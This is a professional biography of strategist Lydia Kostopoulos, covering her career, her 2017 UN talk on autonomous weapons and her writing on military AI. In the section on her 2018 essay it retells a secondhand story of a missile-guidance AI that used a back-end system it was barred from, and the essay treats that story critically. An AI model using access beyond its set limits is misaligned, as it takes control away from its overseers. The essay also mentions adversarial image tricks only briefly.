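# Lydia Kostopoulos: a professional biography of the emerging-technology and security strategist

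## Who is Lydia Kostopoulos, and what did she study and teach before 2017?

Lydia Kostopoulos is a strategist who works on emerging technology, defense and security. She taught security studies, worked at the US National Defense University, addressed a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2017 and later advised US Special Operations Command. She then was an executive at the cybersecurity company KnowBe4 and founded a consultancy, the Abundance Studio. Small Wars Journal, an online publication on irregular warfare, describes her as a "senior strategy and emerging technologies advisor". According to the World Economic Forum's *Lydia Kostopoulos*, she weighs new technologies against trends in geopolitics, economics, climate and population.

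Kostopoulos worked at the College of Information and Cyberspace at the National Defense University (NDU), the US Defense Department's university for officers and officials. US defense universities mostly teach people well into their careers and prepare them for senior jobs in strategy and policy. US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) is the military command responsible for special operations forces, such as the Army's Green Berets and the Navy SEALs.

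Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone is not one if a person picks the target and decides to fire. A munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it, comes much closer to being one. Whether it counts depends on the definition, which states dispute. They discuss the matter in Geneva in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of state delegations that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons.

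### Biographical notes as evidence

Most of the public record on Kostopoulos consists of biographical notes, the short descriptions that events, publishers and agencies print about a speaker or author. The person described usually supplies the text, so several copies of a note do not corroborate one another. Small Wars Journal's *Lydia Kostopoulos* and the notes for two podcast appearances, Metacast's *Lydia Kostopoulos* (2019) and KBKast's *Episode 13* (2019), share whole sentences, and all three misname the treaty behind the Geneva talks as the "Convention of Certain Weapons". Three editors are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so the wording almost certainly has one source, probably Kostopoulos herself. Where the three notes agree, they count as one piece of evidence.

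Speakers' agencies have a further reason to flatter, since they sell bookings. AAE Speakers' *Lydia Kostopoulos, PhD* calls her "globally recognized" and lists the United Nations, US Special Operations and MIT among those that have sought her expertise, which could mean a long contract or a single invited talk. Champions Speakers Agency prints a similar list, but its disclaimer says the speakers on its site may never have worked with the agency, so Kostopoulos may not have checked her profile. The profile is also careless in places, naming one firm as "Ethical Intelligence Associates" in the text and "Ethical Associates" in the career list. The career list is still useful because it gives years for her early posts, which the other notes do not.

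It seems reasonable to believe the plain facts in these notes and discount the praise. Anyone can check a degree or a job with a named employer, and a false one would be embarrassing in front of colleagues. The years are less reliable, especially where only one agency gives them. Claims about the demand for her advice carry little weight unless some record of the work survives.

### Education

In high school, Kostopoulos hoped to become a doctor, according to *The World of Lydia Kostopoulos*, a Technocracy podcast episode about her career. Instead, she took a BA in international relations at the American University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates. She then earned an MA in peace, development and international conflict from the University of Innsbruck in Austria and a PhD in political science and security policy from the University of Siena in Italy. These details come from Champions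 Speakers Agency, which doesn't date the degrees. She came to cybersecurity from the study of politics and conflict rather than through a technical degree, which helps to explain the side of the field she worked on.

The biographical notes give no thesis title, year or supervisor for Kostopoulos's doctorate, and general web searches don't either. Siena keeps an open-access archive of dissertations. The University of Siena's *Guide to filing your doctoral dissertation* (2021) bases that practice on a December 2015 resolution of the university's Senate. Kostopoulos probably finished before then, because she was already using the title of PhD while teaching in Abu Dhabi, a job that Champions Speakers Agency dates to 2014. If her thesis is missing from the archive, that may be only because it predates the resolution.

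### Teaching in 2013 and 2014

The earliest post on the agency's list is from 2013, when Kostopoulos became associate professor in intelligence studies at the American Public University System. Intelligence studies covers how governments gather and analyze information about rivals and protect their own secrets. The system, which includes American Military University, teaches mainly online, so she may not have had to live in the United States for the job. Champions Speakers Agency is the only source for this post.

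Her next job is better documented. For 2014 the agency lists her as assistant professor of international security at the Institute of International and Civil Security, without naming a university. *Lydia Kostopoulos*, a speaker's note from the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity conference, places the institute at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and describes her as teaching intelligence and cybersecurity there. The note is in the present tense, so it dates from her time in the post.

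The two sources give her different titles. RSA Conference calls her "Intelligence & Cybersecurity Professor", which is probably shorthand, because conference programs often call any university teacher a professor. Assistant professor is a specific, junior rank in the American system. It is normally below associate professor, so on paper she moved down between 2013 and 2014. But universities define their own ranks, and there is no sign that anyone demoted her.

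While at Khalifa, she was also International Engagement Coordinator for the Cyber Security Forum Initiative, a US non-profit. Champions Speakers Agency dates this role to 2014 as well. RSA Conference describes it only as taking part in "global cyber efforts", without specifying her duties. The same note mentions her fascination with disruptive technology and its consequences for personal, corporate and national security. It is unclear how long she held any of these posts, because the agency gives a single year for each post and no end dates.

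### PA Consulting and the human factor in security

Kostopoulos also worked for PA Consulting, a British consultancy. The agency's career list omits this job and has a gap between 2014 and 2017. KBKast and Metacast both list it among her former posts, between her NDU job and her university teaching. If they run in reverse chronological order, as such lists usually do, she worked at PA between Khalifa and NDU, which would fill the gap. No source gives a date.

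Her rank at PA is also uncertain. RSA Conference's *Dr. Lydia Kostopoulos*, another speaker's note, lists her as "Consultant - Cybersecurity (Human Risk)", while the two podcasts list her as "Principal Consultant", which is the more senior title at most consultancies. She may have been promoted after the conference, or one of the titles may be imprecise.

That work concerned the human factor, security specialists' term for the weaknesses an attacker can exploit in people rather than in software. RSA Conference links her analysis of the human factor to counterespionage, social engineering, business continuity and national security.

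Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access. For example, an attacker who wants to get into a company's network might pose as the IT department and send an employee a link to a convincing copy of the login page. If the employee types in a password, the attacker can use it to log in as that employee. The attack doesn't rely on a flaw in the software, so no software update would prevent it.

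A deceived employee is one kind of insider threat, a term specialists use for more than traitors. Carnegie Mellon University (2022) includes current and former employees, contractors and trusted business partners, and counts both intentional and unintentional harm. Its overview covers espionage, fraud, sabotage, social engineering and accidental disclosure. In *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*, Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues focused on unintentional cases, in which people who "bear no malice" toward an organization still expose it to harm. They collected and analyzed incidents that began with social engineering.

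Counterespionage, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spies, has to deal with both kinds of insider, because an intelligence service can get a document by recruiting an employee or by tricking one. The two call for different defenses. Carnegie Mellon's overview describes a technical one, which searches the last thirty days of email logs for messages of more than 50,000 bytes sent from selected accounts to addresses outside the organization. This search could expose an employee who is mailing files to a rival, but it would miss a receptionist who tells a friendly caller which manager is on leave and who is covering. To prevent that, an organization depends on training and on routine procedures such as hanging up and calling back on a known number.

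Business continuity, also on RSA Conference's list, means keeping an organization running through a disruption. It belongs with the others because one stolen password can let in software that locks a company's files.

Carnegie Mellon's overview and the paper by Greitzer and colleagues describe the field in general and are not Kostopoulos's work. RSA Conference names her subjects but describes no method or findings of her own.

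During the Obama administration (January 2009 to January 2017), she received the US Presidential Volunteer Service Award for unpaid cybersecurity work. The award recognizes hours of volunteer service, not the technical quality of the work. Small Wars Journal, KBKast and Metacast all mention it in the same wording, which doesn't give the year or the organization she helped. Her role at the Cyber Security Forum Initiative falls within the Obama years, but none of the notes connects it with the award.

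## How did she come to work on military AI, and what did she tell the United Nations in 2017?

Kostopoulos worked in cybersecurity before she joined the National Defense University. She was Director for Strategic Engagement at its College of Information and Cyberspace, which teaches cyber and information strategy, when she spoke about autonomous weapons in Geneva.

The biographical notes give her title but not her duties. "Strategic engagement" usually means outreach, such as building ties with other agencies, companies and universities. Joe Billingsley, who held almost the same title by September 2018, did this kind of work. His *Government Information and Cyberspace Leaders Connect* (2018) describes the college's fifth annual Cyber Beacon conference, where national security leaders and experts met at the Fort McNair campus in Washington to discuss decision-making in cyberspace. Kostopoulos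 may well have worked on similar events, but the notes don't mention any.

She probably started at NDU in 2017. The college was called the Information Resources Management College until the defense authorization act for that year renamed it. According to the College of Information and Cyberspace's *Exploring Cyberspace Through Engaging Thought*, the new name was to take effect after some administrative steps. She may have joined earlier and later updated the college's name in her biography, but a 2017 start also fits the gap in Champions Speakers Agency's career list. She was certainly there by November 14, 2017, the date of the Geneva talk.

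Billingsley's byline is dated September 28, 2018, so Kostopoulos had probably left the post by then. Metacast and KBKast both call it a former post in notes from March and April 2019. She therefore seems to have held it for less than two years. Both notes add that she still lectured at NDU.

Why she turned to military AI is less clear. Technocracy's hosts mention her interest in technology and its effect on society, and they credit her love of art with bringing out her "true passion", but this doesn't explain her move into autonomous weapons. The 2019 podcast notes list her jobs without giving reasons for the changes. Her earlier work on the human factor in cybersecurity shares a theme with her talk about whether soldiers will trust a machine, but that doesn't show why she made the move.

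### The Geneva panel

The GGE met at the UN's Geneva offices from November 13 to 17, 2017. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025) explains that states had discussed the subject informally for three years before this meeting began the formal process. Eighty-six countries took part, along with many non-governmental organizations, the most visible of which was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

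Kostopoulos was the last of six speakers on the military effects panel. She began at 11:14 and spoke for seven minutes and 18 seconds, about as long as the other panelists, according to the UN Office at Geneva's log of the recording, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017). She spoke twice more during the discussion, for 33 seconds and then for two minutes.

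Small Wars Journal and the podcast notes say she addressed the UN's member states. That is fair, though it could suggest something grander than a short talk by an invited expert at a treaty meeting. The United States had its own delegation in the room, and Kostopoulos told the delegates that her views were her own. They might otherwise have taken her remarks for US policy, since NDU belongs to the Defense Department.

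The fullest independent account of the session is *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017), published the next day by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Acheson is openly skeptical of autonomous weapons and found this panel more enthusiastic about them than the panels on technology and on law and ethics, but identifies what each speaker argued and which states objected.

### Trust, culture and availability

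Kostopoulos named trust in the technology, cultural acceptance and availability as three things that drive the adoption of autonomous weapons. She was mainly predicting what would lead armed forces to use such weapons, rather than judging whether they should.

Her first point, according to Acheson, was that people will trust a technology only if it performs exactly as they expect. She expected confidence to grow with testing and with explainable algorithms, whose results a person can trace back to reasons. For example, if a targeting program labels a truck as a rocket launcher and shows that it did so because of the shape of the truck's load, an operator can check whether the load is really a stack of pipes.

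Others on the panel agreed that predictability matters. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British Ministry of Defence said that soldiers would never want to use unpredictable equipment, for tactical as well as moral reasons. David Shim, a roboticist at the South Korean institute KAIST, said that a key benefit of human operators is that others can ask them why they made a decision. He suggested building something similar into the weapons.

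But "exactly as expected" is a hard standard for an autonomous system to meet. When China asked how automation differs from AI, Shim said that with automation, people know exactly what will happen. An autonomous machine follows a set of rules, but in situations too complex for people to easily predict the result. An intelligent machine can write new rules and may not obey the ones people gave it. On this account, the standard is easiest to meet for automated machines, which raise the least concern.

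Sweden asked how states could test complex systems well enough to trust them. Shim called for rigorous testing in every scenario people can imagine, rather than tests of a sample of capabilities. Even if a system gets through 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That figure holds only if the battlefield resembles the tests, and an enemy has good reason to make it different.

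On culture, Kostopoulos pointed out that "digital natives", young people who are growing up with AI and related technology, will eventually command troops. Their sense of what is acceptable on the battlefield may differ from that of today's officers. This is plausible, but familiarity with software could also make them more wary of it, since they have seen it crash, misread a face or send a driver down a closed road. Her argument is therefore a better reason to expect attitudes to change than to expect them to become more favorable.

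Availability was the simplest of the three. Kostopoulos said that a state or non-state group can use only the technology it can get, and that the use of AI in weapons will spread as the technology becomes easier to obtain. A missile program needs factories and specialists that few armed groups have, but much of what goes into an autonomous drone, such as cameras, small motors and image-recognition software, has civilian uses and is sold openly. Russia asked how a CCW protocol could control AI development in private companies or a "grey market" in the technology. Patrick Bezombes, a French brigadier on the panel, replied that regulators would first need a technical standard.

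Her warning about non-state groups led to the sharpest exchange over her talk. She had distinguished between law-abiding actors and law-breaking ones. Cuba, Brazil and Sierra Leone objected that all UN member states must be treated equally. Their concern is understandable, because dividing states this way could be used to justify letting some have weapons that others may not. The chair suggested that the distinction was between states and non-state actors. That reading fits her point about availability, but it leaves out states that break the law.

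Egypt asked how autonomous weapons would affect the strategic balance between states, beyond any advantage on a particular battlefield. Kostopoulos said it was too early to say.

### From human only to machine only

Kostopoulos also described human-machine teaming, in which people and machines divide a task, as a range from human only to machine only. The useful question at each point is what a person can still track, change or stop.

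Bezombes gave the panel a similar scale with four levels: teleoperated, supervised, semiautonomous and autonomous. His levels help to show what lies between the two ends of Kostopoulos's scale. The explanation of the terms below is general, and its details may not match what either speaker meant.

- **Human only.** A soldier finds the target, judges it and fires. The soldier can follow events directly and change the plan or stop at any moment before firing.
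- **Teleoperated.** The machine carries the camera and the weapon, and a person steers it and fires from a distance. The person can still change or stop everything, but sees only what the camera shows and depends on the radio link.
- **Supervised.** The machine does part of the work, such as searching an area and marking possible targets, while a person watches. The person can correct or cancel its actions, provided that there is enough time to notice a mistake.
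- **Semiautonomous.** The machine handles longer stretches of the task within limits that a person set beforehand. The person may get only occasional reports and can intervene only at certain points.
- **Machine only.** The machine finds and attacks targets by itself. The person's influence lies in decisions made before the launch, such as where to send it and for how long.

For example, a drone might search a valley for rocket launchers. In supervised mode, its software marks a vehicle and sends a picture to an operator, who sees that it is a tractor pulling a long trailer and cancels the attack. At the machine-only end of the range, the same software is just as reliable and makes the same mistake, but nobody sees the picture to catch the error, so the drone hits the tractor.

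A nominal supervisor may not be able to catch it either. The right to stop an attack is of little use without the time and information to use it. If the drone marks forty vehicles a minute, the operator has a second and a half for each and will probably approve most of them without checking.

The definition of an autonomous weapon was disputed. Bezombes wanted the GGE to consider only future weapons that are outside the military hierarchy and that nobody can control or switch off. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland were concerned about limiting the discussion to future technology. Bezombes's definition would exclude the unsupervised drone from the talks if its owner could recall it, while a broader definition, based on what the machine does without a person, would include it.

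### Reliability and human control

Even if engineers solved the problem of trust and the drone almost never confused a tractor with a launcher, that would not be enough under the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The ICRC set out this position in *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its statement to the same 2017 meeting.

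The legal argument is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot transfer those duties, or accountability for them, to a machine. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC made the same point on the panel that followed Kostopoulos's. She told delegates that the law requires a direct link between what a human operator decides or intends and the outcome of an attack.

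The ICRC then said that such a link requires, among other things, predictability, which is close to what Kostopoulos meant by trust. It also wanted human supervision with the ability to intervene, and limits on the weapon's tasks, types of target, surroundings, operating time and range of movement. The operator must also understand the weapon and the place where it will operate. A weapon could therefore pass every reliability test without meeting these other conditions.

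The rule of proportionality shows why. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The drone may correctly identify a vehicle as a launcher, but the launcher may be parked beside a clinic. Whether to strike then depends on how much the launcher matters that day and how many people are in the clinic, so recognizing launchers more accurately isn't enough to decide. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher on the legal and ethical panel, argued that this kind of judgment involves interpretation and values as well as procedure.

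Brown disagreed that delegating choices to machines creates a gap in accountability. He argued that armed forces already hold people responsible when they misuse equipment or make bad choices, that the commander would remain responsible, and that a gap could appear only if states changed the law. He thought the best way to assess these systems was through national weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful before using it.

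Brown and the ICRC agreed that a human remains responsible, but they disagreed about how far that resolves the problem. Naming a commander as responsible is easy, but it is harder to say what the commander did wrong if a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could foresee or stop. The ICRC's answer is to limit the weapon so that the commander still has real control over the result. That seems the stronger position, because otherwise the commander could be blamed for events he or she could not influence. Lawand accepted that weapons reviews were crucial but warned that states could reach inconsistent results, and that some might develop such weapons with few limits while others restricted them.

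Kostopoulos may well be right that armed forces will adopt weapons that they trust, accept and can afford, but a weapon could meet all three conditions and still be unlawful to use in a particular attack. Explainable algorithms help with responsibility as well as trust, but an explanation can help an operator prevent a mistake only if it comes before the attack, since a later one helps only investigators.

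Her point about culture could weaken part of the ICRC's case. The ICRC appealed partly to the "public conscience" and cited a deep discomfort with weapons beyond human control. If people who grew up with AI feel less of that discomfort, this appeal will be less persuasive. That change would not affect the legal argument, which rests on who has duties under the law, or the moral claim that people cannot hand over responsibility for killing.

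By 2026 the ICRC was asking for a treaty with specific limits. Its advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest. Under that proposal, even a perfectly reliable weapon would be illegal if it targeted people. The ICRC also shares Kostopoulos's concern about availability, since it expects armed groups and criminal organizations to use such weapons too. On November 24, 2026, ICRC president Spoljaric told the UN Security Council again that human control was needed (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

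### The talks after the 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and the convention's consensus rule lets any single country block a stronger one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

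## What did she do for US special operations and for advisory bodies after 2017?

After NDU, Kostopoulos went to ESMT Berlin, a private business school founded by large German companies. Champions Speakers Agency lists her as a senior researcher there in 2018 but gives no department or research subject. The school's Digital Society Institute worked on cybersecurity, which would have suited her, but the agency doesn't mention it.

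She may have left her NDU directorship by June 2018, when Small Wars Journal published her essay *War is Having an Identity Crisis* (Kostopoulos, 2018). The author's note omits the directorship and describes her as a lecturer at NDU and at the Joint Special Operations University (JSOU), USSOCOM's school for special operations personnel. She was therefore teaching special operations students well before 2020, the year the agency gives for her advisory post at the command.

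### The 2018 essay on autonomous weapons

In Geneva, Kostopoulos predicted what would lead armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons. In an essay seven months later, she considered whether they should. She submitted it to Mad Scientist, a US Army initiative that collects ideas about future warfare.

Military writers often separate the character of war, meaning the weapons and tactics of a period, from its nature, which supposedly never changes. Kostopoulos began with James Mattis, who had long defended that view. Before his officers returned to Iraq in 2003 and 2004, Mattis wrote to them that the enemy there would not have perplexed Alexander the Great. In February 2018, when he was Secretary of Defense, a question about artificial intelligence led him to say that he was no longer sure. (The essay gives the year as 2017, apparently by a slip.)

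She turned to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who called war a continuation of politics by other means, to work out what a change in war's nature would be. (She places him in the 17th century, but he was born in 1780.) If war is a tool of politics, fighting that serves no political purpose is no longer war. She thought autonomous weapons might lead to such fighting.

She worried partly about control, because people choose much of the data that goes into a machine-learning system but often can't tell how it reached a result. She retold a story from former congressman Mike Rogers about an unnamed company testing missile guidance. The company had set limits on what its AI could do, but the AI used a back-end system that was supposed to be off limits. This is weak evidence, because the story is secondhand and it is unclear whether the AI got past a real barrier or failed to follow an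 instruction that nothing enforced. Those two problems would need different fixes.

Her evidence on deception is better. Researchers had altered stop signs in ways that raised doubts about self-driving cars, and others had made a model turtle that an image-recognition program labeled as a rifle. Kostopoulos compared these tricks to the dummy tanks of the Ghost Army, a US deception unit in the Second World War. But unlike a good dummy tank, the turtle doesn't fool people, so human operators would catch some of these tricks if they had time to look. Without operators, one trick could work on every drone that runs the same software.

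She also asked what political purpose a war between machines could serve. Mattis had said that it would serve none if people became spectators. Kostopoulos agreed and called such a war "an expensive and highly technologically advanced cock fight". She suggested that countries could instead fight it as a computer simulation, which would save trillions of dollars and might push politicians back to negotiation.

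The loser of a simulated war can refuse to accept the result. A country that loses a province in a simulation still has its army, so the winner would have to fight for the province anyway. Clausewitz considered a similar idea, that rulers might compare the strength of their forces and skip the battle, and dismissed it as a kind of "war by algebra". In a real battle between machines, the side that loses its drones can no longer keep the other side's drones away from its cities. People would be at risk even if none were fighting, so the war could still serve a political purpose. Kostopoulos may have meant the simulation partly as satire, to make a war of machines look absurd.

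Her practical request doesn't depend on that argument. She wanted to pause the discussion of what autonomous weapons can do so that the country could first decide how it wants to win its wars. She also asked whether citizens of democracies should have something like a referendum on the weapons. Her example was the film *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins what he thinks is a training exercise and then learns that he has wiped out a real species. He is furious because how they win matters to him. His commanders had hidden from him that the battle was real. He might have refused to fight if he had known, and anyone who fights through a screen risks being deceived in the same way.

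### Posts at US Special Operations Command

Kostopoulos held at least two jobs for US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM). The clearest account is The Convergence's *Changing Mindsets for the Future with Dr. Lydia Kostopoulos* (2021), the notes for an episode of Mad Scientist's podcast. She was first a "Strategy and Innovation Advisor" for the J5, the command's directorate for strategy, plans and policy. By January 7, 2021, when the episode came out, she was the science and technology specialist at the Joint Special Operations University (JSOU).

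In the J5 she made forecasts about technology and the "future operating environment", the military's term for the conditions its forces will face. None of those forecasts is public, but forecasters in this field usually start with a trend and consider how it would affect a mission. For example, satellite pictures are getting cheaper and more frequent. If a hostile government can buy a new picture of a valley every hour, a small team can no longer count on hiding a vehicle there overnight. Planners might then look for another way in or practice doing without the vehicle. A forecast like this can be useful even if its date is wrong, as long as the change comes while the equipment and training the command is paying for are still in use.

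At JSOU her job was to develop technology education for special operations personnel. This differs from forecasting because the students need to use what they learn. A sergeant, for example, doesn't need to build an image-recognition program but should know that one trained on pictures of deserts may fail in snow. The Convergence doesn't name any of her courses.

Champions Speakers Agency's entry for 2020, "Senior Science and Emerging Technology Advisor", does not clearly match either job. The word "science" suggests the JSOU post, while "advisor" suggests the J5. The title may also cover both, since JSOU is part of the command.

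She was also adjunct faculty at JSOU in 2021. Adjuncts usually teach part-time, so she could have kept this role after she joined KnowBe4 that year. That would explain why the World Economic Forum, in a note from her time at KnowBe4, says she "continues to work with U.S. Special Operations".

### Humans over Hardware

The title of her talk *Humans over Hardware* echoes "humans are more important than hardware", the first of the "SOF truths", a short list of principles that US special operations forces teach their members. The slides are dated March 2019 but quote a statement from February 2020, so she can't have finished this version before then. The most likely date is March 2020, with an error in the year. Alternatively, she may have given an earlier version in 2019 and updated the slides without changing the date. The later date fits the agency's entry for her USSOCOM post.

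Kostopoulos put recruitment and mindset ahead of equipment. One reason may be her view, expressed earlier in Geneva, that the use of AI in weapons would spread as the technology became easier to get. If both sides can buy the same drone, owning it gives neither an advantage, and the better side is the one whose people find a use for it that the other didn't expect. This argument is weaker for equipment that few countries can make, such as stealth aircraft, because a change of mindset can't make up for not having it.

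Among other things, she proposed bringing in expertise quickly from outside the force. For example, if a team captures a drone with an unfamiliar radio link, the person best able to explain it may be a civilian engineer who designs similar links for farm equipment. Hiring the engineer in the usual way could take months because of the paperwork and security clearance, and by then the enemy may have changed the radio.

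To get the engineer's help within a day, the command would need to guess beforehand which skills it might need, find and clear people who have them, and agree on terms. When the drone turned up, the command could call her and show her the radio without telling her where the team found it.

Two other SOF truths apply to this plan. The first is that competent special operations forces cannot be created after an emergency occurs, and neither can a list of cleared experts. The second is that most special operations require support from outside the special operations forces, so using outside experts is consistent with tradition. The main difficulty is choosing which skills to include. A list from 2015 might have had many experts on roadside bombs and none on small drones. Outside experts also may not know what matters in the field. The engineer might suggest a jammer that works perfectly but weighs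 forty pounds, which makes it little use to a team on foot.

The 2021 podcast was again about mindsets. According to The Convergence, she discussed the future of competition and conflict and how the Army could prepare.

### Advisory work

Kostopoulos combined these jobs with advisory roles, most of which are known only from a line in a biographical note. The dates in this table show when a note mentions the role, not when the role began or ended. Small Wars Journal's earlier note on her probably dates from late 2018, because it describes her game, Sapien 2.0, as due out in early 2019.

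| Body | Her role | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Science for Peace and Security Programme | Participant, later "projects" | Kostopoulos, June 2018; The Convergence, January 2021 |
| IEEE-USA AI Policy Committee | Member | Kostopoulos, June 2018; Small Wars Journal, about late 2018 |
| InfraGard | Member | Kostopoulos, June 2018 |
| Ethical Intelligence Associates | Senior technology advisor | Champions Speakers Agency, 2019; World Economic Forum, 2021 or later |
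| Data Ethics Consortium for Security | Advisor | World Economic Forum, 2021 or later |

The NATO program pays for research projects, workshops and training that bring together scientists from member and partner countries. A participant might run a project for years or give one lecture, and the notes don't show which she did. IEEE-USA represents American members of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, and its AI committee works on recommendations for US policy. InfraGard is a partnership between the FBI and people in private industry who help protect power grids, banks and other critical systems. It has many thousands of members, so her membership doesn't show that the FBI asked for her advice.

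According to a later note in Small Wars Journal, the US Secret Service and foreign governments have also sought her expertise. The note says she advised government bodies on emerging technologies, geopolitics and climate change, but doesn't name them or give dates. On the United Nations, it mentions only "disarmament conversations" about lethal autonomous systems. These could include work with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which studies such weapons, or may just refer to the Geneva panel.

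She also wrote for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank that credits her with seven contributions. One of them, *With new tech comes new responsibilities*, is dated January 30, 2024 on ORF's *AI impact* page. A Marathi version followed on February 16, so the seven may include translations.

### The IEEE report on human words for machines

The IEEE's standards association published a report on the language people use about AI. The report's web page, *Decoupling Human Characteristics from Algorithmic Capabilities*, gives no author or year. Kostopoulos presented the report while she worked at KnowBe4, a job that the agency dates to 2021, and the World Economic Forum says she had worked with the "IEEE Standards Body". She therefore probably wrote the report, and it probably came out in 2021 or soon after.

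The report is about anthropomorphic language, words that attribute human traits to a machine. It names five such traits: learning, analysis, knowledge, foresight and decision-making. IEEE says that keeping such language out of discussions of AI would "give agency to the public and decision makers".

As a general illustration of how each word can mislead, suppose that an army uses software to score roads for ambush risk, and its developers say it *learned* from ten years of incident reports. An officer who read those reports might work out that attackers prefer bends, where trucks slow down. The software, by contrast, adjusted the numbers in a formula until its scores matched the record. Those scores may reflect the bends, or only the fact that one unit filed more reports than the others.

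An officer who *analyzes* a report can ask whether the informant had a reason to lie, but the software uses only the information its designers included, which may not cover informants. An officer who *knows* that a bridge is standing will stop believing it after hearing that the bridge has collapsed, but the software will keep sending trucks there until someone updates the map.

*Foresight* suggests an ability to see new things coming. If attackers have just switched from bombs to drones, ten years of reports about bombs won't help the software much, while an officer may have read about drones in another war. Finally, a person chose the score of 70 above which the software marks a road red, even though the software may seem to *decide* to close it. If that person had chosen 60, the software would have closed more roads.

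A briefer might tell a commander, "The system knows there will be an ambush on this road today." Suppose the software checks 1,000 roads, ten of which will have an ambush, and marks nine of those ten red. It also wrongly marks 5 percent of the other 990 red, or about 50 roads. Only nine of the roughly 59 red roads will then have an ambush. It would be better to say, "The software marked this road red, and about 15 percent of the roads it marks red have an ambush that day."

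After reading the first sentence, the commander would expect an attack and probably cancel the trip. After reading the second, the commander might still cancel a mail delivery but send an ambulance with an escort. The commander might also ask where the 15 percent comes from, which would be less likely if the sentence used the word "knows".

Human terms are still useful as shorthand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as a player that wants to win, since nobody can follow all its calculations. Similarly, the danger in the missile story in Kostopoulos's essay is easier to see if we say that the AI was trying to hit its target and found a way around the rules than if we describe its code. The case for shorthand is stronger with today's large language models, which can write an analysis, answer objections to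 it and correct it. "Analyze" therefore describes them much better than it describes the road software. Human terms do the most harm when they hide how often a system is wrong or who set its limits, because a briefing before an attack needs to include both facts.

Kostopoulos had used such words herself in Geneva in 2017, when she spoke of human-machine "teaming", the usual military term, which makes the machine sound like a colleague. Her account of trust was more careful. She said people would trust a technology if it performed as they expected. That is how people trust a tool, whereas they trust a friend partly because of the friend's intentions.

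The 2018 essay describes AI more loosely. Kostopoulos wrote that researchers had fooled an AI "into believing that a turtle was a rifle", when the program had only given a picture the wrong label. She also asked whether autonomous weapons can "understand the defined political objectives", which is hard to answer because people disagree about what it would take for a machine to understand anything. An army could more easily answer the plainer question of whether its officers have turned the political objectives into limits on targets, places and times, and whether the weapon has kept to those limits in tests.

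## What has she done in industry and independently, and where does she work now?

Kostopoulos joined KnowBe4 in 2021, according to Champions Speakers Agency. She probably started after January 7, when the Mad Scientist podcast still listed her at JSOU. KnowBe4 sells security-awareness training. Its customers can send their employees fake phishing emails, which imitate messages from a bank or a colleague, and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In this job she returned to the human factor, her subject at PA Consulting.

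Her title, Senior Vice President of Emerging Tech Insights, suggests that she explained new technology to customers and the public rather than running the training, but the notes don't list her duties.

In *How AI Is Effecting Brand Imagination*, an interview on the Cyber Crime Junkies podcast, she explained how she came to cybersecurity. The September 11, 2001 attacks drew her to national security, and her doctorate focused on counterterrorism. She then studied insurgents, guerrillas and terrorists at a think tank and noticed that they were using the internet to spread their ideology and to plan and carry out attacks. The interview is undated, but it almost certainly took place in 2024, because Apple had just released its Vision Pro headset.

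While Kostopoulos was at KnowBe4, the World Economic Forum published her article *Here's why closing the cybersecurity skills gap is critical to digitalization*. She argued that attackers increasingly target people, the weakest link in technical systems, and that businesses need to train their staff. KnowBe4 makes the same argument to sell its training. Training does help, but if it cut the share of employees who click on a phishing email from 20 percent to 4 percent, 40 people in a company of 1,000 would still click, and an attacker may need only one. The company therefore also needs defenses that work after the click, such as a physical security key that won't log in to a fake site.

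In the 2024 interview she was more worried about deepfakes, convincing AI copies of a person's face or voice. The host described an employee who had sent $25 million to criminals after a video call in which everyone else was fake. Kostopoulos suggested digital identities that work like a fingerprint nobody else can copy. For example, the finance chief's computer could sign each call with a secret key, and the employee's computer could check the signature. This would stop the fraud only if the employee refused unsigned calls, even from a "boss" who claimed the signing program had crashed, so training would still matter. She acknowledged that countries had not yet agreed on a common system for such identities.

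In the same interview, she said IEEE had commissioned her to write its report on human words for machines.

No source gives the date she left the company. The World Economic Forum page still lists her KnowBe4 title and has a 2024 copyright line, but websites often update those lines automatically. The host of the 2024 interview asked about her work at Abundance Studio instead, so she had probably left KnowBe4 by then.

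### Abundance Studio

Champions Speakers Agency says Abundance Studio dates from 2023. AAE Speakers calls it a "boutique consultancy" and says Kostopoulos helps clients plan what to develop and which partners to work with as technology changes.

The notes for another podcast, Life As A..'s *Life as a Strategy and Emerging Tech Advisor*, list multinational corporations, academia and foreign governments among those she has worked with. The Social-Engineer Podcast's *The Imagination Dilemma with Dr. Lydia Kostopoulos* (2025) has a longer list, including the European Commission, NATO, technology companies and design agencies. These lists probably cover her whole career, since she worked with the United Nations and US Special Operations years before she founded Abundance Studio. They therefore don't show who has hired the firm.

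Kostopoulos told Cyber Crime Junkies about a workshop for a packaging company that wanted to know what the future held for it. She pointed out that small aircraft that take off vertically, like helicopters, would need packaging too. When one participant objected that this was far off, she opened the website of a company already working on vertical-takeoff cargo.

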